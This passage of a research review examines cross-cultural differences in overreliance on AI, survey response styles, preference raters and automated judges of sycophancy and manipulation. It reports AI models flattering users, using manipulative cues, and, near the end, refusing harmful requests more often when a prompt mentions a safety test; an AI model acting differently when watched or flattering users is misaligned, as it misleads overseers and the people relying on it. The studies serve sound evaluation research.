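For the second step, the researchers used Prolific, a website for paid study participants, to recruit 45 bilingual people each for French, German and Japanese. They left out Mandarin because the models hardly ever hedged in it. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. The beginning of a reply, such as "I think it's…", appeared below each question without the answer. People chose whether to use the AI's response or look the answer up later.

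Rathi and colleagues define overreliance risk as

risk = share of confident replies that people rely on × share of confident replies that are wrong,

where a confident reply is one with a strong marker. For GPT-4o, this gives 66.34% × 11.26% ≈ 7.5% in English and 78.91% × 14.85% ≈ 11.7% in Japanese. Out of 1,000 confident replies, a reader would accept about 75 wrong ones in English and 117 in Japanese.

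| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People rely on a confident reply | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| GPT-4o's confident replies that are wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Risk with GPT-4o | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |
| Risk with Llama 3.1 70B | 23.6% | 23.4% | 41.1% | 41.9% |
| Risk with Llama 3.1 8B | 25.2% | 34.2% | 47.5% | 55.0% |

With GPT-4o, the risk in Japanese was 1.57 times the risk in English. People relied on confident replies 1.19 times as often in Japanese, and those replies were wrong 1.32 times as often, so the model's errors contributed more to the gap than people's reliance did. People relied on confident replies least in French, but the risk was still higher than in English because GPT-4o made more mistakes in French. If its error rate had been 11.26% in every language, the risk would have been 6.1% in French and 7.0% in German,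 both lower than in English, and 8.9% in Japanese.

The error rates are mainly of historical interest, because all three models date from 2024 and newer ones are much more accurate. If a newer model's confident replies were wrong 3% of the time in both languages, the risk would be 2.0% in English and 2.4% in Japanese. The reliance rates may remain valid for longer because they describe how people react to phrases, although using better models could change those reactions too.

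The risk figures are rough even for 2024. They combine mistakes on exam questions with reliance on geography trivia. They also depend on the assumption that people accept wrong answers as readily as right ones, although someone who saw the answer might recognise that it was the wrong capital city. GPT-4o included a marker in only 29% of its English replies, compared with 77% of its Japanese ones, and the researchers discarded replies without one. The English error rate is therefore calculated from a fairly unusual set of replies.

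Most replies in ordinary use have no marker of confidence or uncertainty. People relied on these plain replies more than on confident ones, but somewhat less in French and German than in English. French and German speakers may therefore be more cautious than English speakers about the replies they see most often.

### Why hedging did not protect readers of Japanese

Participants relied on Japanese replies more than on English ones whether the marker was weak, moderate or strong, even though GPT-4o hedged so much in Japanese.

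The example below shows how this can cancel out the benefit of hedging. The English shares, the 59% and the reliance on strong markers are roughly real, and the other numbers are invented.

| | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Replies people rely on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of English replies | 4% | 54% | 42% | |
| Share of Japanese replies | 59% | 20% | 21% | |
| Reliance in English | 20% | 45% | 66% | 53% |
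| Reliance in Japanese, if people read markers as in English | 20% | 45% | 66% | 35% |
| Reliance in Japanese, if people discount hedges | 45% | 60% | 79% | 55% |

Reliance is 55% because people discount the extra hedging in Japanese. If they read Japanese markers as they read English ones, that hedging would cut reliance from 53% to 35%.

Discounting hedges makes sense where people say "I think" even when they are certain, because the phrase is then poor evidence of doubt. Routine hedging may also explain why participants relied so heavily on confident Japanese replies, since someone who leaves out the usual hedge is presumably very sure. GPT-4o was still wrong about 15% of the time when it left out the hedge.

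The 11.7% figure covers only confident replies, so it doesn't by itself show that hedging failed to help. To find out whether hedging helped, researchers would have to add up the risk over all kinds of reply, weighted by how often the model uses each. If people discount Japanese hedges only slightly, the extra hedging could still reduce the total risk.

### One person, two languages

Comparing the same person's answers in two languages keeps differences between people from affecting the result. If someone relies on 80% of replies in Japanese and 65% in English, the gap doesn't come from a difference in education or general trust in AI.

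The risk table loses part of this advantage because its English figure averages all three bilingual groups. The 12.6-point gap between English and Japanese therefore partly compares Japanese–English bilinguals with French or German speakers. Rathi and colleagues report separately that the Japanese–English group relied more on Japanese markers than on English ones, so the direction of the difference doesn't depend on the averaging. But each participant saw only five strong markers per language, so one unusual phrase could noticeably change the size of the difference.

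The English questions could also have been used to compare the groups in the same language. If Japanese–English bilinguals relied on English replies more than the other groups did, language couldn't be the reason, and this would be some evidence of a difference between the people.

The design isolates the effect of language, not culture, because a Japanese speaker has the same cultural background when a question appears in English. Everyone in the experiment also spoke more than one language. This could matter a lot, because *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025) reports that bilingual and non-bilingual people relied on imperfect translations in different ways. The non-bilingual users relied on the translations too much, apparently because they had no way to evaluate them rather than because they were confident in them. A person who reads only Japanese may similarly have fewer ways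 to check a chatbot's answer than someone who can also search in English.

Bilingual people may also be used to chatting with AI in only one of their languages. In *RealityTest* (2026), most participants whose main language was Hindi used AI in English, while Spanish speakers used Spanish. *Beyond Bilingual* (2026) surveyed 42 multilingual students, mostly from Curaçao and Aruba. They most commonly preferred Papiamentu with family, Dutch at university and English with AI. If participants in a bilingual experiment have rarely seen a chatbot write in their first language, they may be reacting partly to the novelty.

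### A weak assistant in one language

Testing the same people in two languages works best if using AI in one language doesn't change how they use it in the other. *Mind the Gap!* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 32 bilingual people in writing-related jobs. Each wrote two advertisements for the World Wildlife Fund, one in English and one in Spanish, with help from a small Llama model. Half began in English and half in Spanish. The model was worse in Spanish at following instructions and producing persuasive text.

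The most popular feature drafted new text on request. People who began in English used it 28 times for their English advertisement, compared with 10 times for those who had already worked in Spanish. The researchers conclude that people wrongly applied their experience with the weaker Spanish assistant to the English one. Tiredness is an unlikely explanation, because people used the feature more for the Spanish advertisement when it came second.

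However, the group that began in English used the feature more in both languages. With only 16 people per group, a few enthusiasts placed in that group by chance could have produced both results. The two statistically significant comparisons involve the same people, so the second adds less support than it seems to. A baseline task would have shown whether the groups differed from the start.

Rathi and colleagues randomised the order of the languages, so carry-over shouldn't systematically favour either one. Carry-over could still make people's behaviour in the two languages look more alike than if each person had used only one.

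The difference in use had no visible effect on readers. Biswas and colleagues had 720 US residents each read an advertisement and then divide £1.50 between themselves and the charity. Average donations were about the same whichever language the writers had started in. A test of only the finished text's persuasiveness would have missed the change in how people used the assistant.

### Trust and behaviour in the US, Taiwan and Turkey

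In *Influence of Culture, Transparency, Trust, and Degree of Automation on Automation Use*, Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2020) recruited 120 students each in the US, Taiwan and Turkey. The students supervised five simulated drones with help from conventional automation, not a chatbot.

The researchers chose the countries to represent three types of culture. In theory, people in "dignity" cultures such as the US trust quickly, people in "honour" cultures such as Turkey trust slowly, and people in "face" cultures such as Taiwan defer to authority. Because the experiment included only one country of each type, it can't show whether any differences in the results come from the type of culture or from something else that differs between the countries.

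When two drones were about to collide, the automation offered a new route. Some students saw only the offer, while others also saw the predicted collision on the map. After using the system, Americans and Taiwanese reported similar trust in it, and Turks reported less. But among students who saw only the offer, the Taiwanese accepted an average of 11.25 routes, while the American and Turkish groups accepted an average of 5.47.

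A trust questionnaire would therefore have wrongly predicted that Americans would behave like the Taiwanese. Raees and Papangelis explain that such mismatches happen because people may trust a system highly when it agrees with them, or rely on one they distrust when they have little choice. Among students who saw only the offer, the correlation between trust and accepted routes was 0.44 in Turkey, 0.27 in the US and 0.17 in Taiwan. Each figure comes from 30 people measured twice, so the differences could be due to chance.

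Chien and colleagues interpret the Taiwanese result as automation bias, meaning too much deference to a machine. But the route planner was completely reliable, and the system that predicted collisions was right 90% of the time. Accepting every route would have prevented all collisions between drones but caused a few unnecessary detours. The students who refused most routes were therefore closer to relying on the system too little, although many Americans plotted their own routes instead. The experiment doesn't show whether the Taiwanese would have accepted bad routes just as readily.

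When students could see the predicted collision that explained each route, most of the difference between countries disappeared, and what remained was not significant. Turkish students accepted about three times as many routes as they did without this explanation. So the finding that Taiwanese students accept more advice depends on how the advice is presented.

### When low trust goes with overreliance

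The same students also searched images for targets with an aid that marked suspected ones and was often wrong. *The Effect of Culture on Trust in Automation* (2018) covers this part of the experiment. The last four rows of the table show what the students did after the aid's first mistake.

| | US | Taiwan | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in automation before the task, out of 5 | 3.69 | 3.48 | 3.26 |
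| Asked for a clearer image before deciding | 48% | 51% | 42% |
| Followed the aid | 56% | 65% | 62% |
| Followed the aid and were wrong | 33% | 34% | 45% |
| Rejected the aid and were wrong | 11% | 11% | 15% |
| Made an appropriate decision | 53% | 55% | 39% |

Turkish students reported the least trust but had the highest rate of overreliance, at 45%. They didn't follow the aid significantly more often than the others, but they were wrong more often when they followed it. They also checked fewer images and identified fewer targets correctly over the whole task, so difficulty with the task explains the result better than deference does.

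Factors other than culture could plausibly explain that difficulty. The Turkish students used computers for about 18 hours a week, compared with 25 in the US and 31 in Taiwan. The American students came from information science and the others from business. Chien and colleagues had developed their trust questionnaire in all three countries, but that doesn't ensure that the students were equally good at finding targets.

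Results can depend on the type of participant, even without a difference in nationality. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared the tutoring decisions of tutors and Prolific participants. When the AI labelled answers wrongly and gave no reasons, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the Prolific participants 75.5%. A researcher who recruited professionals in one country and crowdworkers in another could easily mistake such a gap for a cultural one.

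### Japanese and American users

*AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026) measured how much of an AI's draft people kept in an experiment on professional emails. Some drafts were indirect, in line with Japanese conventions, and others were direct, in line with American ones. Japanese participants kept slightly less of the drafts than Americans did, whereas Rathi and colleagues' results might suggest that Japanese people rely on AI more.

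Japanese participants kept 90.4% of the indirect drafts and 86.9% of the direct ones, a statistically significant difference. Americans kept 94.5% of the direct drafts and 93.7% of the indirect ones, a difference that could be due to chance. These results don't show that only Japanese users care about cultural fit. Americans kept nearly everything, which left little room for a preference to show, and finding a significant difference in one country but not the other doesn't establish that the countries differ.

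An email has no single correct wording, so keeping a draft isn't overreliance in the usual sense. People may keep a line they find slightly rude because rewriting it isn't worth the effort. But the experiment shows that an assistant's style can affect how much people rely on it, so a test that uses American-style replies everywhere may understate reliance in Japan.

### Human advisers and machines

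Algorithm aversion is when people rely less on an algorithm than on a human adviser even though the algorithm performs better. To compare it between countries, experiments must include both kinds of adviser in each country. The drone and bilingual experiments had no human adviser, so people's choices could reflect a general willingness to take advice.

The 2021 experiments on advice from AI, some of them in the UK and Asia, are more relevant. More recently, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* compared AI advisers with human ones in the US. People accepted the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65%, the opposite of algorithm aversion. Participants found out after each conversation whether they had been right, so the result may not apply where people never learn the correct answer.

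### Findings from single countries

That American project also tested whether people learn to ignore an assistant that gives wrong answers. Participants answered science and logic questions, then discussed five of them with an assistant. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, they accepted an always-right assistant's answers 67% of the time and an always-wrong assistant's 21% of the time. Without this feedback, they accepted the always-right assistant's answers 38% of the time and the always-wrong assistant's 48%.

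The first two of the four experiments used psychology undergraduates at the researchers' own university. People with more scientific training might notice the mistakes without being told, so a replication in another country should measure how well participants know the material. Flattery was the strategy most closely associated with successful persuasion in the study, and that finding seems especially likely to vary with local norms of politeness.

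*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 employees in South Korea. Participants divided an imaginary pension among eleven products. They then saw an AI recommend either a cautious portfolio or a riskier one, assigned at random, and could revise their choice. Of the participants, 81% made a revision, and 95% of those moved towards the recommendation, by about half of the suggested change on average.

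The main result is a pass-through of 37%. Suppose the cautious recommendation is 0 on a scale and the riskier one is 1. If people who saw the cautious one ended up at 0.40 on average and people who saw the riskier one at 0.77, the pass-through would be 0.77 − 0.40 = 0.37. A national taste for safe investments would lower both averages, so it would largely cancel out. Pass-through is therefore a good measure for comparing countries, provided the products and recommendations are the same.

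The pension experiment doesn't measure overreliance, since neither portfolio was simply wrong. It also used advice from GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o in spring 2024, so people may respond differently to current assistants. Choi and colleagues found no detectable change in pass-through when the AI gave a short reason for its recommendation, whereas Turkish students accepted far more routes when they could see the reason. The tasks differ too much to attribute this contrast to nationality.

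Nobody seems to have published a replication of either project in another country yet, which is unsurprising because both papers came out in the second half of 2026. It is therefore unclear whether people elsewhere also keep following an always-wrong assistant when nobody corrects it, whether flattery works as well on them, and whether they also move about halfway towards an AI's financial advice.

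## Surveys of trust in AI and the response styles that distort them

Surveys of trust in AI cover dozens of countries, while reliance experiments cover only a few each. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries, with at least 1,000 in each. The University of Melbourne team worked with the accounting firm KPMG and ran the survey online between November 2024 and January 2025.

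Each respondent read about one kind of AI, chosen at random: generative AI, healthcare AI, AI for hiring and promotion, or AI in general. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how willing they were to do things like "rely on information or content provided by an AI system". The researchers counted people above the midpoint as willing to trust AI. Nigeria had the highest share, at 79%, and Finland the lowest, at 25%.

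The table compares emerging and advanced economies, as the International Monetary Fund classifies them.

| | Advanced economies | Emerging economies |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to trust AI | 39% | 57% |
| Accept its use at least moderately | 65% | 84% |
| Use it at least every few months | 58% | 80% |
| Optimistic about it | 61% | 82% |
| Excited about it | 51% | 74% |
| Worried about it | 64% | 56% |

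Other surveys show a similar pattern. The polling company Ipsos asks people whether products and services that use AI make them excited, and whether they make them nervous. Its *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* reports that across 30 countries in 2025, an average of 52% were excited and 53% were nervous, and that excitement seemed tied to people's economic outlook. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, which covers 32 countries, found more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes Southeast Asians as consistently the most optimistic, but it isn't independent confirmation because it draws on the Ipsos and Melbourne data.

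### Who answers online surveys

Differences in who answers the survey may explain part of the pattern. In the Melbourne study, 87% of the Indian sample had a university degree, compared with 56% of the American sample and 31% of the German one. Gillespie and colleagues acknowledge that online respondents in emerging economies tend to be younger, richer, more urban and better educated than the rest of the population. When they controlled for age and education, the differences between countries remained.

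That check is useful, but it compares Indian and German graduates who are on survey panels, so it can't show what Indians who never go online think. The Pew Research Center, which interviews people in India face to face, reported in 2025 that only 14% of Indian adults had heard or read a lot about AI. In the Melbourne sample, 64% of Indians said they had some training in AI.

A company that wants to know about its users may be right to survey only educated people who are online, but that population is the wrong one for a statement about "Indians" in general.

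### Agreeing, going to extremes and staying in the middle

Response styles could also produce some of the pattern. People may agree with everything, favour the ends of the scale (an extreme style) or avoid the ends (a middling style).

The management scholar Anne-Wil Harzing compared these styles across 26 countries in a 2006 study, which she later discussed in *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (2017). How often people agreed or gave extreme answers varied with national characteristics such as collectivism and power distance, which is how far people accept unequal power. People also gave more extreme answers in their native language and more middling ones in English. Harzing had already looked for this language effect in 14 countries in *Does Language Influence Response Styles?* (2004). Gillespie and colleagues let respondents switch to English, so the choice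 of language may have slightly affected their results.

A tendency to choose answers near the middle of the scale can change the results a lot when researchers report percentages. Suppose half the people in one country answer 3 out of 7 and half answer 5, while everybody in another country answers 4. Both countries average 4.0, but if answers of 5 or more count as willing to trust AI, the share is 50% in the first country and 0% in the second.

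Extreme answers may reflect confidence as well as habit. Harzing reports that people who had learned about differences between countries gave more extreme answers to questions on behaviour, probably because they were more confident. Half the respondents in emerging economies said they had training in AI, compared with 32% in advanced ones, so confidence may also explain some of their firmer answers.

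Reynolds, Diamantopoulos and Simintiras (2006), in *The impact of response styles on the stability of cross-national comparisons*, found that national differences in response style changed with the format of the question. Measuring a country's style on one questionnaire and subtracting it from every later survey might therefore give wrong results.

Gillespie and colleagues had the questionnaire translated into each language and then back into English by different translators. They report that the items in each measure correlate well with one another (Cronbach's alpha between 0.81 and 0.96). But a tendency to agree with every item also makes items correlate, and they report neither a test of measurement invariance nor a correction for response styles in the methods appendix.

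### How much agreeable answering could explain

The Melbourne figures allow a rough check, because a habit of agreeing should raise worry as well as optimism. Suppose the habit adds *a* percentage points to both in emerging economies. Suppose also that a real difference in attitude adds *d* points to optimism there and takes *d* points off worry. The gaps in the first table then give

a + d = 82 − 61 = 21

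a − d = 56 − 64 = −8

so a = 6.5 and d = 14.5. On these assumptions, agreeable answering accounts for just under a third of the gap in optimism.

The questions on benefits and risks give a higher estimate of the effect of agreeable answering. The published national scores for expected benefits average about 3.8 out of 5 in emerging economies and 3.3 in advanced ones, while those for perceived risks average about 3.4 in both. By the same reasoning, agreeable answering would explain half of the gap in expected benefits.

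If the habit inflated answers about trust to the same degree, it would explain 6 to 9 points of the 18-point gap and leave 9 to 12 unexplained. This estimate is rough because people can sincerely expect both large benefits and large risks. If people in emerging economies do so more often, the habit explains less of the gap. But response styles would not usually make the same people report both more optimism and less worry, so some of the difference is probably real.

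Comparisons within a country are probably more reliable than the ranking of Nigeria over Finland, because a stable national response style affects both of the answers being compared. For example, healthcare AI was the most trusted kind in 42 of the 47 countries. In the 17 countries also surveyed in 2022, the average share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43% by the 2024 survey, and the share who were worried rose from 49% to 62%.

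### Comparing oneself with the neighbours

A different problem is that people may rate themselves against those around them, which could make surveys understate the true gap. In *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?*, Heine, Lehman and colleagues (2002) named this the "reference-group effect". It had already been raised as an objection to questionnaires on Japanese collectivism.

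Experts on East Asian and North American cultures agreed that East Asians were more collectivist, but questionnaires didn't show this difference. When researchers changed the group with which people compared themselves, the expected difference grew. They also found larger differences between people from different cultural backgrounds in one country than between people in different countries, which makes sense if people in the same country share a standard of comparison.

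The experts' opinion is weak evidence here, because Takano and Osaka dispute that belief about Japan. The result from changing the comparison group is stronger evidence, since it doesn't depend on the experts being right. *What's wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?* calls the effect widely discussed but under-examined.

If everybody rated their trust in AI only against the local average, every country would average about 4 out of 7, and real differences between countries would disappear. A difference could even reverse if a habit of agreeing with survey statements added half a point to answers in the less trusting country.

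People asked "How much do you trust AI?" may judge their own trust against that of their colleagues. The question "Do you use it weekly or monthly?" is less exposed to this problem because the answer doesn't depend on what colleagues do, although people may misremember.

### Anchoring vignettes

Gary King and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (2004). They asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them, on a scale from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". Chinese respondents reported more say than Mexican respondents did, although Mexicans had recently voted out a party that had governed for 71 years and Chinese citizens couldn't vote for their national leaders.

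The researchers also asked respondents to rate how much say several fictional people without clean drinking water had in government. One was supporting an opposition candidate who looked likely to win. Another couldn't vote, felt that nobody in government cared, and suffered in silence. These descriptions, called anchoring vignettes, give all respondents the same cases to rate. Many Chinese respondents rated their own say no higher than that of the person suffering in silence. When the researchers compared each respondent's self-rating with their ratings of the vignettes, the order of the two countries reversed.

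A survey on reliance could ask "How much do you rely on what a chatbot tells you?", with answers from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely), and add two vignettes:

- Amina asks a chatbot whether she can take a painkiller with her blood-pressure tablets. It says yes. She asks a pharmacist before taking it.
- Daniel asks the same question and gets the same answer. He takes the painkiller without checking.

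Respondents rate Amina and Daniel on the same five-point scale. If y is a person's rating of themselves, and z₁ and z₂ are their ratings of Amina and Daniel, the rescaled score is

- 1 if y < z₁
- 2 if y = z₁
- 3 if z₁ < y < z₂
- 4 if y = z₂
- 5 if y > z₂.

The two respondents below are invented.

| | Own rating | Amina | Daniel | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent in Lagos | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
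| Respondent in Helsinki | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The person in Lagos has the higher raw score for reliance on chatbots, but they give everyone high numbers and rate their own reliance between Amina's and Daniel's. The person in Helsinki uses low numbers and rates their own reliance as equal to Daniel's, so they have the higher score after rescaling.

The method depends on two assumptions. The first, response consistency, is that people use the scale in the same way for themselves as for the characters. This could easily fail for reliance, because relying on AI sounds like a fault. Somebody who never checks a chatbot's answers might give Daniel a 5 but themselves a 3, because they think they would notice a bad answer. If people in one country excuse themselves more than people in another, the rescaled scores are still biased.

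The second assumption, vignette equivalence, is that people everywhere see a character as having the same level of the trait. In a country where pharmacists are nearby, Amina's visit to one is an ordinary precaution. Respondents in a country where the nearest pharmacist is three hours away may rate her trust lower, because she must distrust the chatbot a great deal to make the trip. Her rating then no longer represents the same level of trust in both countries.

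Researchers can check whether respondents put the vignettes in the expected order. This detects some misunderstandings, but not a shift that affects both characters equally. Ties also lose information, because a respondent who rates Amina, Daniel and themselves all at 4 could belong in category 2, 3 or 4.

### Whether stated trust predicts behaviour

Even a comparable measure of trust would be of limited use if trust didn't predict what people do. Across the Melbourne sample, the correlation between trust in AI and self-reported frequency of use was 0.48, so trust accounts for about 23% of the variation in reported use. Both answers come from the same questionnaire, which may inflate the correlation.

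Trust in AI can also fall while its use rises. In the 17 countries surveyed twice, willingness to rely on AI fell, but the share of employees using it at work rose from 54% to 67%.

Employees who trusted AI more tended to check its answers less, but used it only slightly more. In a statistical model by Gillespie and colleagues that also included AI literacy and experience of AI at work, an increase of one standard deviation in trust went with only 0.05 standard deviations more use, but 0.24 less "critical engagement", which includes verifying an answer before using it. The result for critical engagement is more relevant to overreliance, though it describes individuals pooled across countries and need not hold for national averages. Turkish students in the drone experiments reported the least trust but followed wrong advice most often.

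Two-thirds of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output at least once without evaluating it. This figure doesn't measure how often the output was wrong, and admitting to such reliance may be more embarrassing in some countries than in others.

### What usage records can check

Usage records kept by AI companies are not affected by response styles. In its *Economic Index* report of September 2025, Anthropic compared each country's share of Claude use with its share of the working-age population. Singapore's use was more than four times what its population would predict, India's about a quarter and Nigeria's about a fifth. In the Melbourne survey, by contrast, 92% of respondents in India and Nigeria said they used AI at least every few months, compared with 73% in Singapore.

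This contrast suggests that the survey's figures for India and Nigeria don't represent those countries' whole populations, but it doesn't prove that the survey answers were false. Indians and Nigerians may mostly use AI products other than Claude. The records also measure use rather than the number of people, so a few programmers can outweigh many occasional users.

Usage records are a poor check on trust, because people may avoid a chatbot they trust if it's expensive, or use one they distrust because their employer pays for it. Usage counts also don't show whether the advice was right or whether anyone followed it. Companies could use conversation logs to estimate how often a model in each country drops a correct answer after a user objects, but no public usage data appear to measure sycophancy or overreliance this way. Overreliance would be harder to estimate even with the logs, since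 most people don't tell a chatbot what they did with its advice.

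## Raters, automated judges and simulated participants

Raters influence a sycophancy evaluation twice. Developers first ask people to pick the best of several replies to the same message, and train the model to write more replies like the ones they pick. Later, other raters or a language model label which of the trained model's replies are flattering or manipulative. If both groups of raters come from the same culture, the evaluation can miss a preference they share. For example, if both groups enjoy effusive encouragement, the model will learn to give it and the second group will see nothing wrong with its replies.

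### Who the raters are

The early preference datasets came from small groups of raters. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, describes about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or South-East Asia. Their location is weak evidence of whose norms the model learned, because OpenAI wrote their instructions and favoured applicants whose labels matched those of its own researchers. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, report that 115 raters made the 169,352 comparisons in HH-RLHF, an English dataset that Anthropic released in 2022.

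Later datasets include more information about each rater. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), people talked to 21 models about subjects of their own choice and scored the replies. The *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains safety ratings of conversations in which somebody tried to provoke a chatbot into a bad answer. For *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), people rated how offensive they found social media comments. In Community Alignment (Zhang and colleagues), raters chose the best of four replies, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English.

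| Dataset | Raters | Where they were from | What they rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | Born in 75 countries | 8,011 conversations |
| DICES, larger set | 173 | US and India | 990 conversations |
| DICES, smaller set | 123 | US | 350 conversations |
| D3CODE | 4,309 | 21 countries in eight regions | 4,554 comments |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | 233,319 comparisons |

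A dataset can cover many countries and still draw on a narrow range of people. PRISM and D3CODE accepted only people who could work in English, and PRISM's raters were disproportionately white, Western and educated. *PLURAL* (2026), a newer dataset on values in several countries, also criticises PRISM for leaning heavily towards the West. DICES has the most direct comparison of Americans and Indians, but Aroyo and colleagues' paper focuses on its smaller set, which has only American raters.

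None of these datasets includes ratings of sycophancy. They can show how much raters' judgements vary between countries, but raters may agree about flattery even if they disagree about insults.

### Countries and individuals

When Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models by region, some ranked far from their overall positions. Llama-7B was seven places lower among participants from Asia, and Mistral-7B was seven places higher among those from Africa. But the order also changed a lot when they drew random samples of 100 people from the whole dataset, and the top ten models were then nearly tied. Some of the regional differences could therefore be due to which individuals happened to take part.

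Participants' preferences also differed when they asked the same question, for example when several religious and irreligious participants asked whether God exists. In the US sample, which roughly matched the census, no model was the favourite in more than 45% of the conversations where people could choose it.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar spread in a survey of 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples from the five Community Alignment countries. Participants chose between model-generated replies that the researchers had curated to express different values, such as religious tradition or personal autonomy. In every country, the average person was close to the middle, but many people had clear preferences in each direction. A model adapted to the average Brazilian would therefore suit many Brazilians badly.

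Davani and colleagues report substantial regional differences in what people found offensive, and raters from China, Brazil and Egypt stood out. They also found that raters' moral values shaped these differences. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023) also found differences between countries in the same region, and recommends looking at the values of particular countries instead of broad regions.

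One result from Davani and colleagues allows a rough comparison of regional and individual differences. On average, North American raters said they didn't understand 6% of comments, and raters in sub-Saharan Africa said this about 2%. The standard deviations were 9 and 5 percentage points, so the gap is about half a standard deviation. If the two groups are the same size, region explains about 7% of the variation between raters, and the other 93% is between people in the same region.

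The direction of this gap is odd, because all the comments were in English and North Americans should have understood them best. They may have been more willing to admit confusion, or more aware of slang they didn't know. Researchers usually discard these answers, so they would lose more ratings from some regions than others.

A difference of half a standard deviation can still affect a score a lot when raters give yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose 16% of people in one country would call a reply sycophantic. If people in another country are, on average, half a standard deviation more inclined to see flattery, and opinions follow a normal distribution, 31% of them would call it sycophantic.

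### Panels of three

Large differences between individuals make small panels of raters unreliable. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) examined a multilingual benchmark in which three people rated the emojis that models produced for sentences. Differences between the raters accounted for 22.1% of the variation in scores, while differences between the models accounted for 0.7%. Claude 3 Haiku ranked anywhere from first to last, depending on which rater was dropped.

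Three raters were too few to make the ranking reliable by the usual standard, however many sentences were added. Reaching that standard with the existing 290 sentences would have required 27 raters.

Having few raters also makes comparisons between countries unreliable. Suppose individual raters' average scores have a standard deviation of 1 point on a seven-point sycophancy scale. With three raters per country, the difference between two countries' averages has a standard error of √(1/3 + 1/3), or about 0.8 points, so two countries with identical norms could easily appear to differ by a whole point. With 27 raters per country, the standard error falls to about 0.3. Rathi and colleagues' certainty ratings came from three people per language, so some of the differences they found between languages may be due to those particular people.

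### Whether raters reward agreement

Many researchers suspect that models flatter users because raters prefer flattering replies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three datasets, including Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on models' replies. An LLM judge rated how far each reply challenged or validated the user, and the researchers compared the ratings of the replies people preferred with those of the replies they rejected.

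| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred reply was more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred reply was less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap | +10.6 points | +8.6 points | +1.5 points |

The gap is small in all three datasets, and smallest in Community Alignment, whose raters come from five countries. Community Alignment has more ties, but these explain only part of the difference. Among pairs in which one reply was more agreeable, people preferred it 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, but about 52% of the time in Community Alignment. When a user made an unjustified moral claim about a conflict, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more validating reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less validating one.

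The datasets differ in much more than nationality, so comparing them doesn't show that people outside the US are less fond of flattery. Chatbot Arena's voters choose what they like for their own reasons, whereas Community Alignment's raters were trained and paid by the hour. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also suggest that the Community Alignment task may have encouraged people to think about values. Comparing Indian and American raters within Community Alignment would be a fairer test, because they followed the same procedure.

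Raters can also choose only from the replies they see. Zhang and colleagues had models write four replies to each of a set of everyday questions. In 60–80% of cases, none of the four expressed traditional values, or none put security ahead of self-expression. Similarly, if all four replies to a bad business plan are enthusiastic, a rater who would have preferred a blunt warning cannot show it. Developers could therefore hire raters in many countries and still learn little about how much candour people want.

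### Judges on clear and borderline cases

Testers increasingly use LLM judges because hiring people to read tens of thousands of replies costs too much. Akbulut and colleagues used one to look for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency. Its accuracy was 0.948 on clear examples labelled by university professors, but only 0.573 against human labels on a harder set.

The harder set consists of replies that an earlier version of the judge flagged, so it contains far more borderline cases than ordinary conversations. Accuracy on ordinary conversations is probably between the two figures. But nearly everybody recognises a crude threat, so borderline cases matter most for comparisons between cultures.

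Experts also labelled a few of the hard replies, and agreed with the judge more than with lay raters. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.15 between experts and the judge and −0.046 between experts and laypeople. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the judge captured a more stable idea of manipulation than the laypeople did. But 0.15 is very low, so the results mostly suggest that people don't agree on what counts as manipulation in borderline cases. It is also unclear why experts should set the standard for whether a message puts unfair pressure on ordinary users.

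The judge then scored conversations from the UK, the US and India, but the validation doesn't include separate accuracy figures for each country. An appeal to family duty might seem manipulative to a British rater and ordinary to an Indian one. Any measured difference between the countries in how often the model used such cues could therefore partly reflect the judge's standard.

### A judge checked in five Indian languages

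In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) checked their automated judge separately in each language. They tested whether models refuse harmful requests more often when the prompt mentions a safety test. A Gemma model judged 47,880 replies in English and five Indian languages, mainly labelling them as refusals or compliance. One native speaker per Indian language then reviewed 320 of its labels.

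The researchers report both the rate of agreement and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

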